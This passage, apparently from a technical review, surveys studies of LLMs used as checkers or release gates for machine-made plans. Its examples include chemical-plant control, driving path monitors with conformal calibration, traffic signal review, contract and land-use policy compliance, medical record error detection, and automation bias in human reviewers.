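| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, second protocol | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B, second protocol | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B, second protocol | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, second protocol | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

With repeated decisions, the plant did worse with the LLM judge than with no validation. The judge approved some proposals that led to stops and rejected others that might have prevented them. Under the second protocol, the judge slightly improved results for GPT-5 nano, made no difference for two models and worsened results for the smallest. The second protocol also replaced the LLM's fault diagnosis with a coded one and gave clearer feedback after rejections, so the difference between the first two rows may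 have several causes.

A total of seven stops is so common because the same seven scenarios ended in a stop under nearly every arrangement. Four involved a loss of cooling in the condenser, and a separate analysis found that no single permitted action would have kept the plant within its limits. The other three involved a leak. A validator therefore had few other stops to prevent in most of the second protocol.

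The coded rules helped Llama most, apparently by prompting it to act rather than by blocking bad actions. In the four scenarios with a single failed pump, Llama did nothing without validation, but with the ADMIT rules it started the spare pump within two and a half minutes. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that filling in the record and reading the rejections may have steered the model towards a usable command. An optimizer whose plans were checked this way would not get this benefit, because filling in a record does not improve its plans.

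Each combination ran only once per scenario, so small differences may be due to chance. Suppose the simulator saved four scenarios that were lost without validation and lost none that were saved without it. If the two arrangements were equally good, all four differences would favor the same arrangement one time in 8. The same calculation gives one time in 2 for the judge's two extra stops and one time in 32 for Llama's fall from 13 stops to 7, which is harder to attribute to chance.

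The simulation also paused while the software was deciding. Under the second protocol, GPT-5 nano took an average of 8 seconds per decision with no validation, 20 with the judge, 28 with the ADMIT rules and 118 with the simulator. Qwen3 8B took 398 seconds (6.6 minutes) with all the ADMIT gates. A failed reflux pump stops the plant 6.9 minutes after the fault, and in a separate test the monitoring software needed up to two minutes to detect one. In a real plant, Qwen3 8B's decision would typically have come too late.

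### The leaking drum

One scenario shows how a sensible-looking action can make things worse. Vapour from the top of the column condenses and collects in a drum. Pumps return part of this liquid to the column as *reflux*, which cools the top of the column, and take the rest away as product. If the amount of liquid in the drum is $M$, then

$$\frac{dM}{dt} = \text{condensed} - (\text{reflux} + \text{product} + \text{leak})$$

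Normally 153.2 kmol (kilomoles, a measure of the amount of a substance) condenses into the drum each hour, 80.0 returns to the column and 73.2 leaves as product, so the drum's level is steady. The fault adds a leak of 100 kmol an hour. The level controller can respond by cutting the product flow, but even with that flow at zero, the drum loses 80 + 100 − 153.2, or about 27 kmol an hour. With no intervention, the plant stopped 36 minutes after the leak began.

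Without validation, GPT-5 nano lowered the setpoint for the drum's level. This brings the target closer to the falling level but also makes the controller take out more product. The plant stopped after 13 minutes. With the simulator, the system reduced the feed rate and raised the target temperature at the top of the column. The higher target reduces the reflux, and cutting it by about a third would be enough to stop the drum draining if the other flows stayed the same. The plant kept running until the leak ended.

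A proposal to lower a setpoint can stay within the permitted range, cite a real reading and follow the written procedure. The ADMIT rules without simulation could therefore approve it, because they check the justification for an action, not its effect. Giving the LLM more background information did not reliably help either. In further trials on six scenarios that had gone badly, GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini sometimes proposed more reflux while the drum was draining, even when the prompt included the relevant information.

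The judge showed the same weakness during a slower fault. When a hydrogen vent gradually lost capacity, GPT-5 nano repeatedly cut the feed and changed the pressure setpoint. Although the judge reviewed these steps, the drum still ran low and the plant stopped about four hours into the run, after the vent had recovered.

An optimizer with the drum's balance in its model would be unlikely to lower the setpoint, but one whose model omitted the leak might.

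### Stronger models and longer sequences

The trial is weak evidence about how well an LLM would check a numerical planner's plans before release, because LLMs wrote all the actions, the model that proposed each action also judged it, and all the models were small. A judge that makes the same errors about reflux as the proposer will probably approve the proposer's mistakes.

A stronger, separate judge may still approve bad designs if it has to predict physical behaviour without a simulator. In *Vibe Building* (2026), an LLM designed buildings and revised them until they passed a check. When an LLM judge replaced the simulator, 49% of the designs passed but only 21% met the requirements, so 58% of the approvals were false. With a stronger, separate judge, 57% were false. When the simulator decided, 78% of the designs passed, and all of those met the requirements. The judges were given the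 brief, the building code's limits and the design's dimensions, but none of the simulator's results. A checker that receives those results has a much easier task.

*Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) tested newer models on a different simulated chemical plant. Claude Sonnet 5, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash could adjust setpoints and start prepared procedures, and a six-hour simulation screened most of these actions. Sonnet at high reasoning effort kept the plant running in all 39 runs, compared with 24 for basic automatic control. Removing the simulation check changed nothing, because it had rejected none of Sonnet's proposals in 468 decisions. A check adds little when the proposals are already good, which could also be true of a check behind a mature optimizer. Conventional advanced control also completed all 39 runs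 and produced more than Sonnet.

The plant shut down in three of the 156 runs with LLMs, each time after actions that had passed the check. In one run, GLM-5.2 reacted to a disturbance that would have settled by itself. It took five actions over about six hours, which together drained a vessel about seven hours after the last action. The simulation had tested each action separately and only six hours ahead. Weekly rosters could fail in the same way if each week obeys the rules but one nurse ends up working every weekend. The checker could catch this only if it had the previous rosters.

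*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends also monitoring slow actions after they are approved, by comparing the plant's actual behavior with the predicted behavior.

Alhazmi's check also let through many pointless actions, because it tested only whether an action would make things worse. The LLMs intervened in 40 of the 60 runs that needed no action, almost always harmlessly. A stricter check is possible, but in a small pilot with DeepSeek it cut the share of time that the plant ran without handing control to an operator from 100% to 41%.

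The LLM's performance depended heavily on the summary it read. At first the summary listed the product's target and actual composition separately, and in one scenario Sonnet left the product 13.6 percentage points off target. When Alhazmi added the deviation to the summary, the error fell to 0.2 points with the same model and prompt. This supports having code do the arithmetic before a checker reads a plan.

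A company's simulator may read the same wrong data as its planner and so miss the resulting errors. With the mistyped forecast of 350 pallets a week for depot C, for example, it would show no chilled food spoiling. These trials mostly avoid this problem by giving the simulator an exact copy of the plant.

### A monitor with a calibrated miss rate

In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) use a *vision-language model*, an LLM that also reads images, to check the paths proposed by a trained driving planner. Software draws each path on the front-camera image, and the model judges whether the path is safe. A path counts as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds in the CARLA driving simulator causes a collision.

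The models' own verdicts were poor. Qwen3-VL-8B flagged only 4.6% of the unsafe paths and Cosmos-Reason2-8B 39.1%. Marques and colleagues therefore used *conformal prediction*, which sets an alarm threshold from past cases with known outcomes. The simplest version works as follows:

1. Choose the highest acceptable miss rate $\alpha$, here 10%.
2. Collect $n$ paths that are known to be unsafe, and have the model estimate the probability $\hat p$ of a collision for each.
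3. Give each path the score $1-\hat p$, which is high when the model wrongly thought the path safe.
4. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold $\hat q$. (The brackets mean rounding up.)
5. Raise an alarm for a new path if its score is at most $\hat q$.

With 99 unsafe paths, the threshold is the 90th score. If that score is 0.97, the monitor raises an alarm whenever the model's estimated chance of a collision is 3% or more. An overconfident model therefore gets a very low alarm threshold.

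The guarantee comes from counting. If the new path is unsafe and is the same kind of case as the 99 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it falls in the first 90 is 90%, so

$$P(\text{no alarm} \mid \text{unsafe}) \le \alpha$$

This holds however bad the model's estimates are, but a bad model will need a threshold that flags nearly everything.

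Marques and colleagues made two changes. They replaced the model's stated answer with a *probe*, a simple classifier that estimates the collision probability from the model's internal activity just before it answers. They also let the threshold vary with the scene. Similar past scenes count more when the software sets a local threshold $\hat q_{\text{loc}}(x)$ for scene $x$. A separate set of cases, 856 of them unsafe, then supplies a fixed correction, calculated by the same ranking method from the differences between the scores and their local thresholds. The monitor raises an alarm if

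$$1-\hat p(x) \le \hat q_{\text{loc}}(x) + \hat q_{\text{corr}}$$

They tested the monitor on 15,321 video frames from scenarios that it had not seen, 2,489 of them with unsafe paths:

| Version | Qwen: unsafe flagged | Qwen: safe flagged | Cosmos: unsafe flagged | Cosmos: safe flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own verdict | 4.6% | 0.3% | 39.1% | 1.9% |
| Full monitor | 89.6% | 51.8% | 88.4% | 44.5% |
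| Same threshold for every scene | 77.5% | 27.7% | 80.5% | 30.4% |
| No probe | 99.2% | 95.6% | 99.6% | 99.0% |

The full monitor came close to the 90% target, but it also raised an alarm on about half of the safe paths. With Qwen, only a quarter of alarms were real, even though 16% of the test paths were unsafe. If one path in 1,000 were unsafe and the rates stayed the same, one alarm in about 580 would be real. Marques and colleagues did not test what the car should do after an alarm, so the trial doesn't show whether the car would crash less often or how much the alarms would slow it down.

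The formal guarantee doesn't strictly apply to this test. It requires the old and new unsafe cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning any of them could equally well have been the new one. Marques and colleagues acknowledge that neighbouring video frames resemble each other and that the test scenarios differed from the earlier ones. The version with one threshold for every scene has the same guarantee in theory, but it missed about 20% of the unsafe paths instead of 10%. The full monitor's better result is therefore an experimental finding, and it was sensitive to the settings used to measure how similar two scenes are.

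Even where the assumption holds, the 10% limit is an average, so the monitor could miss far more collisions in fog than in sunshine. The limit also doesn't cover false alarms or the share of approved paths that are unsafe.

A company could calibrate an LLM check of its plans in the same way if the checker gives a score, not just a verdict. For a miss rate of 1%, the formula needs at least 99 faulty plans. With fewer, the formula points to a score beyond the end of the list, so the checker has to flag every plan. With exactly 99, there is a 37% chance that the true miss rate is above 1%, because the guarantee covers only the average miss rate across all the sets of 99 plans the company might have collected. An acceptance test with 299 faulty plans and no misses gives more confidence.

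The probe is harder to copy because it needs access to the model's internal activity, which providers of closed models generally don't offer, and because it was trained on 19,528 frames with known outcomes. Much of the monitor's skill may come from that training rather than from the model's general knowledge. Marques and colleagues did not compare the monitor with a classifier trained on an ordinary image model.

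### Reviewing a traffic signal's next phase

*LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (Shi, 2026) describes a design close to a release gate. A trained predictor forecasts the queues at a junction for the next minute, and a controller chooses which direction gets the green light. If the queues suddenly grow or the two best choices score about the same, an LLM reviews the decision. It is given the current queues, the forecast, the proposed action and the timing rules, and it accepts the action or recommends another.

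A coded filter makes the final check on the LLM's output. In Shi's example, the north–south light has been green for 25 seconds, and the LLM approves a ten-second extension. The maximum is 45 seconds, so the filter would have cut a 30-second extension to 20. If the LLM's reply is unreadable, the controller's original choice goes ahead. This design is fail-open, but the system can't hold the decision because a junction always has to show some signal.

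Shi's comparison includes a version without the LLM, which is the right way to isolate what the review adds. But Shi describes the figures as "illustrative simulated results" and says real simulation outputs should replace them. The reported 14.4% reduction in waiting time during a traffic surge is therefore not evidence that the review works.

Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonLight*, did run such a comparison. Their controller learned by trial and error on ordinary traffic, using road sensors that count vehicles but don't recognize ambulances. A vision-language model describes what the cameras show, and an LLM keeps or changes the controller's choice. Code accepts only signal phases that are available at that moment. Average waiting times, in seconds, were:

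| Simulated junction | Emergency vehicles, controller alone | Emergency vehicles, with review | Other vehicles, controller alone | Other vehicles, with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 13.2 | 1.5 | 11.5 | 12.7 |
| Massy, France | 12.3 | 2.5 | 10.8 | 12.9 |
| Hong Kong, one approach blocked | 29.6 | 6.1 | 20.5 | 16.7 |

The review can help when the reviewer has information that the planner lacks. In the blocked-road case, the controller detected a growing queue and could keep giving it a green light, even though no vehicle could move. The reviewer had camera images that showed the barrier. The depot manager's email about the cold store likewise contained information that the planner lacked.

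The gain for emergency vehicles partly reflects a weak starting point. Two other trained controllers kept them waiting only 5.2 and 5.7 seconds in Hong Kong without any review. Pang and colleagues also did not test a simple coded rule that gives a green light to any ambulance the cameras detect, which might have achieved much of the gain. *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, finds no evidence yet that such models control signals better than specialist controllers, and recommends leaving hard constraints and fallbacks to verified controllers.

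The language model's instructions mattered as much as the information it received. In Hong Kong, Pang and colleagues tried a prompt that included the traffic rules and camera descriptions but gave no priorities or reasoning steps. With this prompt, emergency vehicles still waited 11.3 seconds, and other vehicles waited 19.9 seconds, compared with 11.5 under the controller alone. Drivers would have been better off without the review, but a coded filter would not have caught the problem because every signal was permissible.

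## Comparisons with human reviewers on written rules and records

Many rules exist only in prose, so no sound verifier can check whether a plan breaks them. Researchers instead compare an LLM's findings with those of professionals. The professionals and the LLM read the same documents and record a verdict on each rule, and the researchers count how many verdicts match.

These comparisons treat the specialists' verdicts as correct, but specialists can be wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 documents break a rule and the specialists find 40 of them. An LLM that finds all 50 will seem to have raised ten false alarms, while one that finds only the specialists' 40 will seem perfect. High overall agreement can also hide missed breaches when most documents follow the rules, just as high accuracy can when most plans are sound.

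People wrote most of the land-use plans, medical records, contracts and other documents in these studies. The results are much more useful for judging how well an LLM applies written rules than for judging whether it can find a fault in a long table of figures.

### Land-use plans and wetland protection

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Using ChatGPT to evaluate the integration status of wetland conservation*, tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 25 Nebraska comprehensive plans, the long documents in which US local governments set out how land may be used. For each of 56 indicators, such as a goal of no net loss of wetlands, a plan scored 0 if it did not meet the indicator, 1 if it partly met it and 2 if it fully met it.

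The researchers used five plans to develop the prompts and kept 20 for the test. GPT-4o mini rewrote its own prompts over about 1,000 rounds, at a cost of roughly \$150, and added an explanation and a scoring guide for each indicator. The table shows agreement with the human scores on the 20 test plans. The last column treats scores 1 and 2 as the same. Its figures for the basic prompts are averages of the paper's results for each indicator.

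| Model and prompt | Agreement on the score (0, 1 or 2) | Agreement on present or absent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic | 47.7% | 71.8% |
| GPT-4o, optimized | 62.2% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o mini, basic | 43.4% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4o mini, optimized | 58.8% | 69.5% |

The optimized prompts made GPT-4o much better at distinguishing partial from full compliance, but no better at detecting whether the plan covered the subject at all. A company whose gate only checks whether a required element is present would have gained nothing from using them with that model. Testing on held-out plans was also a useful precaution, because GPT-4o mini had reached 65.4% on the five development plans.

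Results varied widely between indicators. On whether the subject was present, GPT-4o with the optimized prompts agreed with the human scores for 95% of plans on wetland definitions, wetland maps and the no-net-loss goal. It agreed for only 40% on low-density building standards and 30% on road standards, which is worse than tossing a coin. Agreement exceeded 80% on 16 of the 56 indicators. (For coordination with environmental organizations, the paper gives 95% agreement on the three scores but 35% on presence. Both can't be right, because merging two scores never turns agreement into disagreement.)

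GPT-4o sometimes gave plans credit for passing mentions. Butler County's plan suggests restricting development in flood-prone areas, and the model gave it a 1 for low-density building standards, which the plan does not contain. In other cases, it treated a statement about reviewing the plan regularly as a formal maintenance procedure. If the model were deciding which plans to release, mistakes like these would become false approvals. But it also scored some plans too low, for example by overlooking Antelope County's work with state historic sites and federal agencies. The published figures don't show whether its scores were more often too high or too low.

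Percent agreement can be misleading. For York County's plan, GPT-4o matched 70% of the human scores, but Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was −0.16. The plan was weak, so presumably most of its scores were 0, and a model could match many of them without finding the few policies the plan did contain.

The human scoring was unusually careful, with two researchers scoring the plans independently and a third reviewing them all before the experiment. Even so, when Lin and colleagues checked the disagreements with GPT-4o, they found relevant passages that all three had missed. When they used the model to look for further human errors, it also flagged some correct scores.

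Some disagreements came from differences in information rather than judgment. The human reviewers could see maps, while the models received only text, with at most 20 retrieved passages per question. GPT-4o is also an old model, and current ones would probably do better.

### Inserted errors in cancer records

Targeted Oncology's *AI Models May Serve as Scalable Adjunct to Oncology Documentation Workflows* (2026) describes an experiment in which Peter May and colleagues inserted errors into invented patient records. In complex discharge summaries, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 97.8% of the errors and GPT o4-mini-high found 87.8%. Oncology specialists found 47.8% on average, and Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model that a hospital can run on its own computers, found 35.6%. The errors included wrong chemotherapy regimens and laboratory values that did not match the rest of the record.

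This is strong evidence that a good model can notice planted contradictions in a long medical document, which is close to checking a plan for consistency. It is weaker evidence that Gemini would make a better gatekeeper than a specialist, because Targeted Oncology gives no false-alarm rate for the models or the specialists. It also does not state how long the specialists had or whether they knew that the records contained errors. May and colleagues themselves warn about false alarms and inappropriate corrections.

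Human reviewers' performance can vary a great deal between settings. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* cites a figure of up to 10% for the subtle but consequential errors that experienced radiologists miss, whereas the oncology specialists missed about 52% of inserted errors. The figures come from different tasks, so they don't show that radiologists are more careful. A company that wants to know whether an LLM would improve on its own reviewers has to test both on the same plans, with the reviewers working at their usual pace.

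Testing on real errors avoids the artificiality of inserted ones, but records of real errors include only those that somebody noticed. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, used such records, collecting 4,480 reports from one hospital with their later modifications. A company's log of corrected plans also leaves out the faults its staff missed, so a checker that does well on it may still miss those faults.

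### Contracts and a company's playbook

The most detailed test of policy compliance uses non-disclosure agreements, contracts in which companies promise to keep each other's information secret. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) compared five real contracts with each of 95 guidelines from a company's internal playbook, which gave 475 decisions. The company's legal and business staff supplied or verified the correct answers. The results by contract imply that 64 of the 475 were breaches, or 13.5%, although the paper's text puts the share at roughly 30%.

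In the simplest arrangement, GPT-4.1 received one guideline and the whole contract and decided whether the contract complied. A second prompt told it to reason as lawyers do, by stating the issue and the rule before applying the rule to the contract. The third arrangement, PolicyGuard, translates each guideline into a logical formula in advance. The rates below follow from the paper's results for each contract:

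| Method | Breaches caught | False-alarm rate | Alarms that were real | Breaches among approved decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 72% | 22% | 33% | 5.4% |
| Legal-reasoning prompt | 81% | 27% | 32% | 3.9% |
| PolicyGuard | 84% | 5% | 72% | 2.6% |

GPT-4.1 was too strict here, unlike the judges that approved most invalid comments on students' code. A program that approved every contract would have been right 86.5% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the direct question. PolicyGuard caught only slightly more breaches than the legal-reasoning prompt but raised about a fifth as many false alarms.

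One guideline concerns what counts as confidential. The company objects if a contract protects written information that nobody has to mark as confidential, or spoken information that nobody has to confirm in writing. An LLM answers five true-or-false questions about the contract, and code combines the answers:

$$\text{breach} = (W \wedge \neg M)\ \vee\ (O \wedge \neg C)\ \vee\ V$$

Here $W$ means that the contract protects written information, $M$ that this information must carry a mark, $O$ that the contract protects spoken information, $C$ that someone must confirm spoken information in writing, and $V$ that the contract waives marking altogether. The symbols $\wedge$, $\vee$ and $\neg$ mean "and", "or" and "not". If a contract protects both kinds of information and requires marking but no written confirmation, the second bracket is true and the system reports a breach.

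In PolicyGuard, the LLM never decides whether the contract complies, which makes the verdicts more stable. Malik and colleagues repeated each decision ten times at temperature zero. When asked directly whether a contract complied, GPT-4.1 was right 76.1% of the time on average, but it got only 69.1% of the decisions right in all ten runs. For PolicyGuard, the figures were 93.4% and 92.1%.

Part of the gain came from a step before the formulas, in which the system restates the guideline as a precise rule in plain language. When GPT-4.1 received this restatement along with the original guideline and still made the decision itself, its accuracy rose from 76.1% to 84.4%, nearly half of the total improvement. A company could therefore start by rewriting vague clauses, which would also help its human reviewers. The rest of the gain came from the separate questions and the coded logic together,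 and the experiment didn't measure their effects individually.

A stronger model may also need less help from PolicyGuard. On 40 of the guidelines and four contracts, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 85.0% accuracy with the original text, compared with 75.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. PolicyGuard with the older Sonnet 4.5 reached 87.1%, or about three more correct decisions out of 160 than Opus. Malik and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from the system's design rather than the model. Their results with GPT-4.1 were clearly better still, which supports this conclusion, but the comparison with Opus suggests that newer models could reduce that advantage.

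### Exceptions, missing facts and conflicting clauses

An exception can cause either kind of error, depending on what the checker overlooks. In the confidentiality rule, marking works like an exception because protecting written information is acceptable if the information must be marked. If the LLM misses the sentence that requires marking, the system raises a false alarm, but if it misses the sentence that extends protection to spoken information, the system may approve a breach. Suppose clause 7.2 of the wholesaler's handbook allowed late chilled deliveries when the depot manager had arranged cover. A checker that never saw the manager's email about the cover would hold a sound plan, while one that thought an email about Friday's cover applied to Saturday would release a faulty plan.

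Poor retrieval can cause the same errors. Malik and colleagues score the detection of breaches with F1, which combines the share of breaches caught with the share of alarms that are real. A perfect score is 100. GPT-4.1 scored between 42.2 and 42.9 with the whole contract, depending on the prompt, and between 27.5 and 31.3 with only the paragraph that a similarity search ranked highest. When an LLM selected three paragraphs, the best score was 42.5, about the same as with the whole contract, but the false alarms remained.

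Contracts are short compared with tax codes. *DeonticBench* (2026) has 6,232 tasks on US federal taxes, airline baggage rules, immigration and state housing law. Leading models did poorly on the hard subsets, and more reasoning did not consistently help. Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026), in *DAR*, point out that the rules in such tasks are long and refer to each other, so a model may miss the one it needs. They let models look up the statutes while working, which improved on the best earlier results, but weaker models often did worse on numerical tasks while using far more text. The wholesaler's handbook is probably short enough to avoid the problem, but a hospital's staff agreement that refers to national working-time law may not be.

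PolicyGuard's questions allow only true or false, even when facts are missing, so a contract that doesn't mention marking gets the same answer as one that states marking is unnecessary. This is often right for a contract, where an unwritten safeguard doesn't exist, but it can be wrong for a plan, because the manager may have arranged cover without telling the people who prepare the checker's data. The formula can handle an "unknown" if code checks whether the missing fact could change the result. If $W$ is false, the first bracket is false whatever the value of $M$. If $W$ is true and $M$ is unknown, the bracket is unknown too, and the plan should go to a person unless another part of the formula already proves a breach.

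Conflicts between clauses are harder to test. *Policy-as-Skill* (2026) describes a benchmark of 600 cases, 150 of which test whether a system recognizes conflicting policies. The correct answer to all 150 is "needs review", so a system that always gave that answer would score perfectly on them. They therefore can't show whether a checker distinguishes real conflicts from apparent ones. A single expert chose the reference answers, and the policies are short texts written for research. PolicyGuard applies each rule separately, so it would report a breach of one rule without detecting that another rule required the same wording.

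A checker can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems* (2026) tested whether six open models could both identify the violated policies and give the right verdict. Their best results ranged from 33% to 55%. If a checker rightly rejects a plan but names the wrong clause, staff may correct something that was not the problem and resubmit the plan with the original fault.

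### Translating a rule into code

Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, compared direct questions with rules translated once into logic. Claude Opus 4.7 made the translation. For each case, a second LLM extracted the facts without seeing the policy, and a solver applied the rules. The table gives the range of accuracy across four open-weight models:

| Rules | Cases | Direct question | Translated rules |
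|---|---|---|---|
| Airline baggage fees | 300 | 1–38% | 61–100% |
| Income tax | 300 | 0–7% | 31% |
| Basketball player trades and salaries | 216 | 25–39% | 36–50% |
| Workplace conduct | 300 | 95–96% | 93–97% |

The translated rules did far better on baggage fees, where the answer depends on weights, prices and a long fee table. When the researchers rewrote each question in six ways, for example by adding distracting details or a frustrated tone, the rules' accuracy fell by at most seven percentage points. A baggage question took about 1,200 tokens instead of 11,700, because the LLM no longer had to read the policy each time.

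The direct questions were a weak comparison, however, because the models' replies averaged 63 tokens on baggage fees and 28 on income tax, which left almost no room to write out a calculation. A current model that reasoned at length or ran code would probably do much better, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to what a company would gain.

The tax results show the main danger of translation, which is that a mistake in a translated rule gives the same wrong verdict in every case the rule covers. All four models scored exactly 31%, although they differ greatly in size and ability. The models only extracted the facts, and all four used the same translated rules. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that the translations have gaps in some areas, and a gap in the tax rules would explain why a better model made no difference.

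Translating the rules into formulas brought no consistent benefit on workplace conduct. The rules are simple, such as a ban on working under the influence of drugs or alcohol, but it is hard to decide whether a described situation fits them. The LLM has to make that judgment with or without translation. The phrase "where reasonable" in a staff agreement presents the same problem. A formula can contain a variable called "reasonable", but something still has to decide whether it is true.

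Translation should suit numerical plans better than contracts or customers' questions, because most of the facts are already data. Code can read a nurse's shift times from the roster and compute the rest period. An LLM would be needed only to extract facts from notes and emails, such as whether the nurse agreed to a short break between shifts.

The solver can also reveal ambiguity in a rule. In 94 of the 300 baggage cases, the airline's rules allowed two or three different fees, depending on which bag counted as free. Nair and colleagues added an instruction to choose the lowest fee. A release gate could instead send a plan to a person whenever it passes under one reading of the rules and fails under another.

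A person can approve the translation before the company relies on it, but reading the formulas may not be enough. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) warns that LLMs can produce plausible but incorrect rules, especially from ambiguous wording, and that a simple rule language may not express limits that involve time or probability. Rest periods and delivery windows both involve time. A ward manager who understands the staff agreement may not read logic, so it would help to show worked cases with each rule, such as a break of ten hours and 59 minutes and one of exactly eleven hours.

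The worked cases should include sound plans as well as faulty ones. PolicyGuard tests each rule on a passage that breaks it, and an LLM repairs the rule if the system misses the breach. This test can't detect a rule that is too broad, since such a rule also catches the breach. In one case, the LLM answered every question correctly, but the formula that combined its answers flagged an acceptable contract. Reviewers simplified the formula and tested it on several differently worded clauses.

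In another case, the fault was in a question that asked whether information had to carry a confidentiality mark "at the time of disclosure", although the company's rule did not depend on timing. The reviewers changed the question and left the formula alone. This is an advantage over a single long prompt, where a change meant to fix one rule can affect the verdicts on others.

An approved rule can also be incomplete. For example, a hospital could use code to check that every discharge plan includes follow-up appointments, medication, patient education and symptom monitoring, but the code would still approve a plan with the wrong dose.

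Sometimes a rule should stay as it is even when a flag needs no action. Malik and colleagues describe a rule that correctly flagged a clause, but the legal reviewers decided that the clause needed no action in that contract. The reviewers recorded an exception for the contract and left the rule unchanged, because a narrower version might have missed breaches in later contracts.

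## Evidence on the people who receive checked plans

Doubtful plans go to a person, and the staff who carry out approved plans may notice faults that the LLM checker missed. The check therefore improves the final result only if people act on its correct warnings and keep looking for faults in the plans it approves.

Radiotherapy clinics have used automated planning and second checks for years, so they offer some of the most direct evidence on how people review machine-made plans. This evidence is older and comes from systems without an LLM, so it can show how reviewers respond to a checking aid but not how well an LLM would work as one.

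### Second checks in radiotherapy

In *Development and validation of a checklist*, Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022) gave eight physicists ten automatically generated treatment plans each. Five of the ten contained a deliberate error, such as treatment of the wrong side of the body or a badly scaled dose. After a two-week break, the physicists reviewed ten more plans with a 90-item checklist. In a second experiment, 14 trainees reviewed ten plans each, some of them with an 18-item checklist.

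| Reviewers | Errors found without the checklist | Errors found with it |
|---|---|---|
| Physicists | 27 of 40 (68%) | 35 of 40 (88%) |
| Trainees | 21 of 40 (53%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |

The physicists' improvement was statistically significant, but they all worked without the checklist first, so practice may explain part of it. The second experiment avoided this problem by assigning trainees to the two groups at random, though several people in the checklist group dropped out. The gain was similar, but with so few people it could be due to chance (p = 0.08). (The paper also gives an average of 2.9 errors found per trainee without the checklist, whereas 21 errors among eight people is 2.6.)

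The checklist was most useful to people who could judge the items on it. Physicists found 25% of the badly scaled doses without it and 75% with it. In another case, the area the plan covered didn't match the area the doctor had prescribed. All the physicists noticed this error with the checklist, and half noticed it without. Among the trainees, only one of the six with the checklist noticed it, and none of the eight without. A flag from an LLM is likely to have the same limitation, so the gate should send it to someone who knows the subject.

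Participants said the checklist did not change how long a review took. The published results cover only the errors found, so they don't show whether the checklist also led reviewers to reject more plans that were sound.

*AutoLock* (Dewhurst, Lowe and colleagues, 2015) describes a coded check that a Manchester hospital began using in January 2014. Before a planner can finalize a treatment plan, code runs 31 checks and marks most results "pass", "fail" or "for review". The planner has to tick off each item marked for review and can override a failure. The software then confirms that nobody has changed the plan since the checks, and a second person reviews the plan independently. After a one-month settling-in period, these reviewers' rejection rate over the next five months was 32% lower than in the five months before the hospital introduced the check.

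Rejections may have fallen because planners corrected more faults before the second review, as Dewhurst and colleagues interpret it. But reviewers may also have looked less carefully because they knew that software had checked the plan. Rejections fell by about 70% in two categories that closely matched AutoLock checks. That fits both explanations, because a reviewer who trusted the software would check the items it covered less carefully.

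The software's logs support the first explanation, since AutoLock prompted planners to change 28% of plans. Dewhurst and colleagues warn that this figure overstates the number of real errors, because planners had started running the checks on unfinished plans. The audit does not include a count of faults in plans that passed both reviews, which would have settled the question.

The plans in the checklist experiment came from the Radiation Planning Assistant, a system that automates planning for clinics with few specialists. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Radiotherapy Contouring and Planning* (Court, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how a second algorithm of a different design checks parts of the system's work, such as the outlines of healthy organs, because two independent methods are unlikely to fail in the same way. The outline of the target, the tissue that should receive the radiation,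 depends on human review. The system has no second algorithm for it because differences there probably reflect doctors' treatment philosophies rather than errors.

Radiation oncologists judged whether they could use each algorithm's outlines unchanged. They accepted 49% of the first algorithm's outlines of the optic chiasm, where the nerves from the eyes cross, and 95% of the second's. They accepted 85% of the first algorithm's outlines of the rectum and 40% of the second's. If the algorithms disagree, the second may well be wrong, so a person should look at the case.

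The oncologists also disagreed with each other. One found the outlines of lymph nodes in the head and neck usable with at most minor edits in 12% of cases, while three others found them usable in 72% to 100%. Court and colleagues did not measure how many errors the second algorithm caught.

### Accepting a wrong approval

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two errors that result from it. In an *error of commission*, someone follows wrong advice, for example by changing a sound plan after a false alarm. In an *error of omission*, someone fails to act because the system raised no warning. When a model checks plans before release, errors of omission are the main danger because a false approval can discourage the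 next person from looking for problems.

The effect can be very large even among experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. People would come to trust a checker at a release gate in the same way, through a long series of correct approvals.

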